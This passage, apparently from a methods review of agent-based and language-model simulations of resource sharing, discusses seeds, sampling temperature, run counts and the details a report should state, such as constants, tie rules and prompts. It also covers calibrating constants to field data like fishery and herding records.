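The sampling temperature, which controls how often the model outputs less likely words, was 0.7. Each condition had 12 seeds, and the study had 1,080 runs in total. The one-sided p-value for the difference between the two sets of games is 0.05, the lowest this ranking can give, because there are only 20 ways to divide six games into two groups of three. More runs of each game would make the individual results more precise, but only more games could provide stronger evidence for the general pattern.

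Ilami and Heydari used a single model. This let them attribute the differences to the links, but it left open whether their result holds for other model families, and they don't claim that it does. A follow-up could repeat two or three of the most informative conditions with several models. For example, three levels of scarcity, four wordings, three models and ten seeds require 360 runs. At 200 model calls per run, as in their study, that makes 72,000 calls, about a third of what they used.

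Researchers should test the effect of the language model's temperature separately. Lowering it to zero makes the responses more repeatable but doesn't make the result more general, because the agents may then follow a single course of events that another prompt or starting position would have changed. The simulation should also use separate seeds for random events in the world and for the model's choice of words, so that a researcher can vary one without the other.

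### What a report should state

Readers can judge a simulation only if they know what the researchers ran and what they left untested. The most useful details are often small:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every constant, its unit and the reason for its value | Readers can check feasibility for themselves |
| The order of steps in a round | An upkeep charge or collapse check can come before or after a harvest |
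| How the program handles ties and exact thresholds | These rules can decide who survives or reproduces |
| The range of each constant tested, including settings that failed | Sensitivity depends on the range |
| Number and length of runs, seeds and the full spread of results | Averages and short runs can hide a collapse |
| Reward formula, discount factor, learning rate and training length | Each can change what agents learn |
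| Full prompts, exact model version, date and sampling settings | Product names and summaries don't identify what ran |

The row on ties is based on Galan and Izquierdo's finding that Axelrod's description didn't specify what happens when all agents have the same score, and that different ways of handling this can change the long-term results significantly. It is similarly unclear how often agents pay upkeep in DECIDE-SIM.

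Readers can settle most such questions by consulting published code. Barfuss provides the notebooks behind every figure, the simulation scripts and a file that recreates the software environment. The harvesting model on CoMSES Net has been updated for a newer release of NetLogo, the program it runs on. A written description is still needed, because someone who only reruns a program will reproduce its mistakes. Galan and Izquierdo wrote their own version from Axelrod's text and so discovered what the text left out.

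A report should also list the constants that the researchers chose after seeing results, as the norm-formation study with the two lakes does. Otherwise, readers might mistake a large effect at a carefully selected setting for a typical one.

### Calibrating constants to field data

Sensitivity analysis can show that a result holds for some values and not for others, but it can't determine which values are realistic. Researchers can use field data for that. One agent-based model of a Philippine tuna fishery takes its default values from interviews with fishers and official fishery reports. The herding simulations discussed earlier use livestock numbers that researchers can compare with real herds.

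Calibration is most valuable when a result changes within the plausible range of a constant. If measured upkeep in the two-agent model is between 0.5 and 1, sharing helps with or without storage, and only the size of the benefit is uncertain. If upkeep is between 1.1 and 1.3, whether sharing helps over three rounds depends entirely on storage, so storage capacity should be measured next. If upkeep is between 1.8 and 2, equal sharing is harmful with or without storage, so measuring storage more accurately would not change the conclusion.

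Researchers can have good reasons not to calibrate a model. A simple model may be meant only to show that a mechanism is possible, as the two-agent model does for storage and social dilemmas. Some constants, such as the ethical weight of a learning agent, have no direct counterpart in the field. A model with many adjustable constants can also match past data for the wrong reasons, so a good fit doesn't prove that its agents behave like people.

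Even where data exist, a single calibrated value can look more precise than the data justify. Average food intake may be well documented while the correlation between neighbours' bad years is not, and the value of sharing depends on both. It is safer to use the data to set a range for each constant, keep any measured relationships between constants, and run the sensitivity analysis within those limits. For example, if upkeep is higher where food is harder to find, varying the two independently would produce many unrealistic environments.
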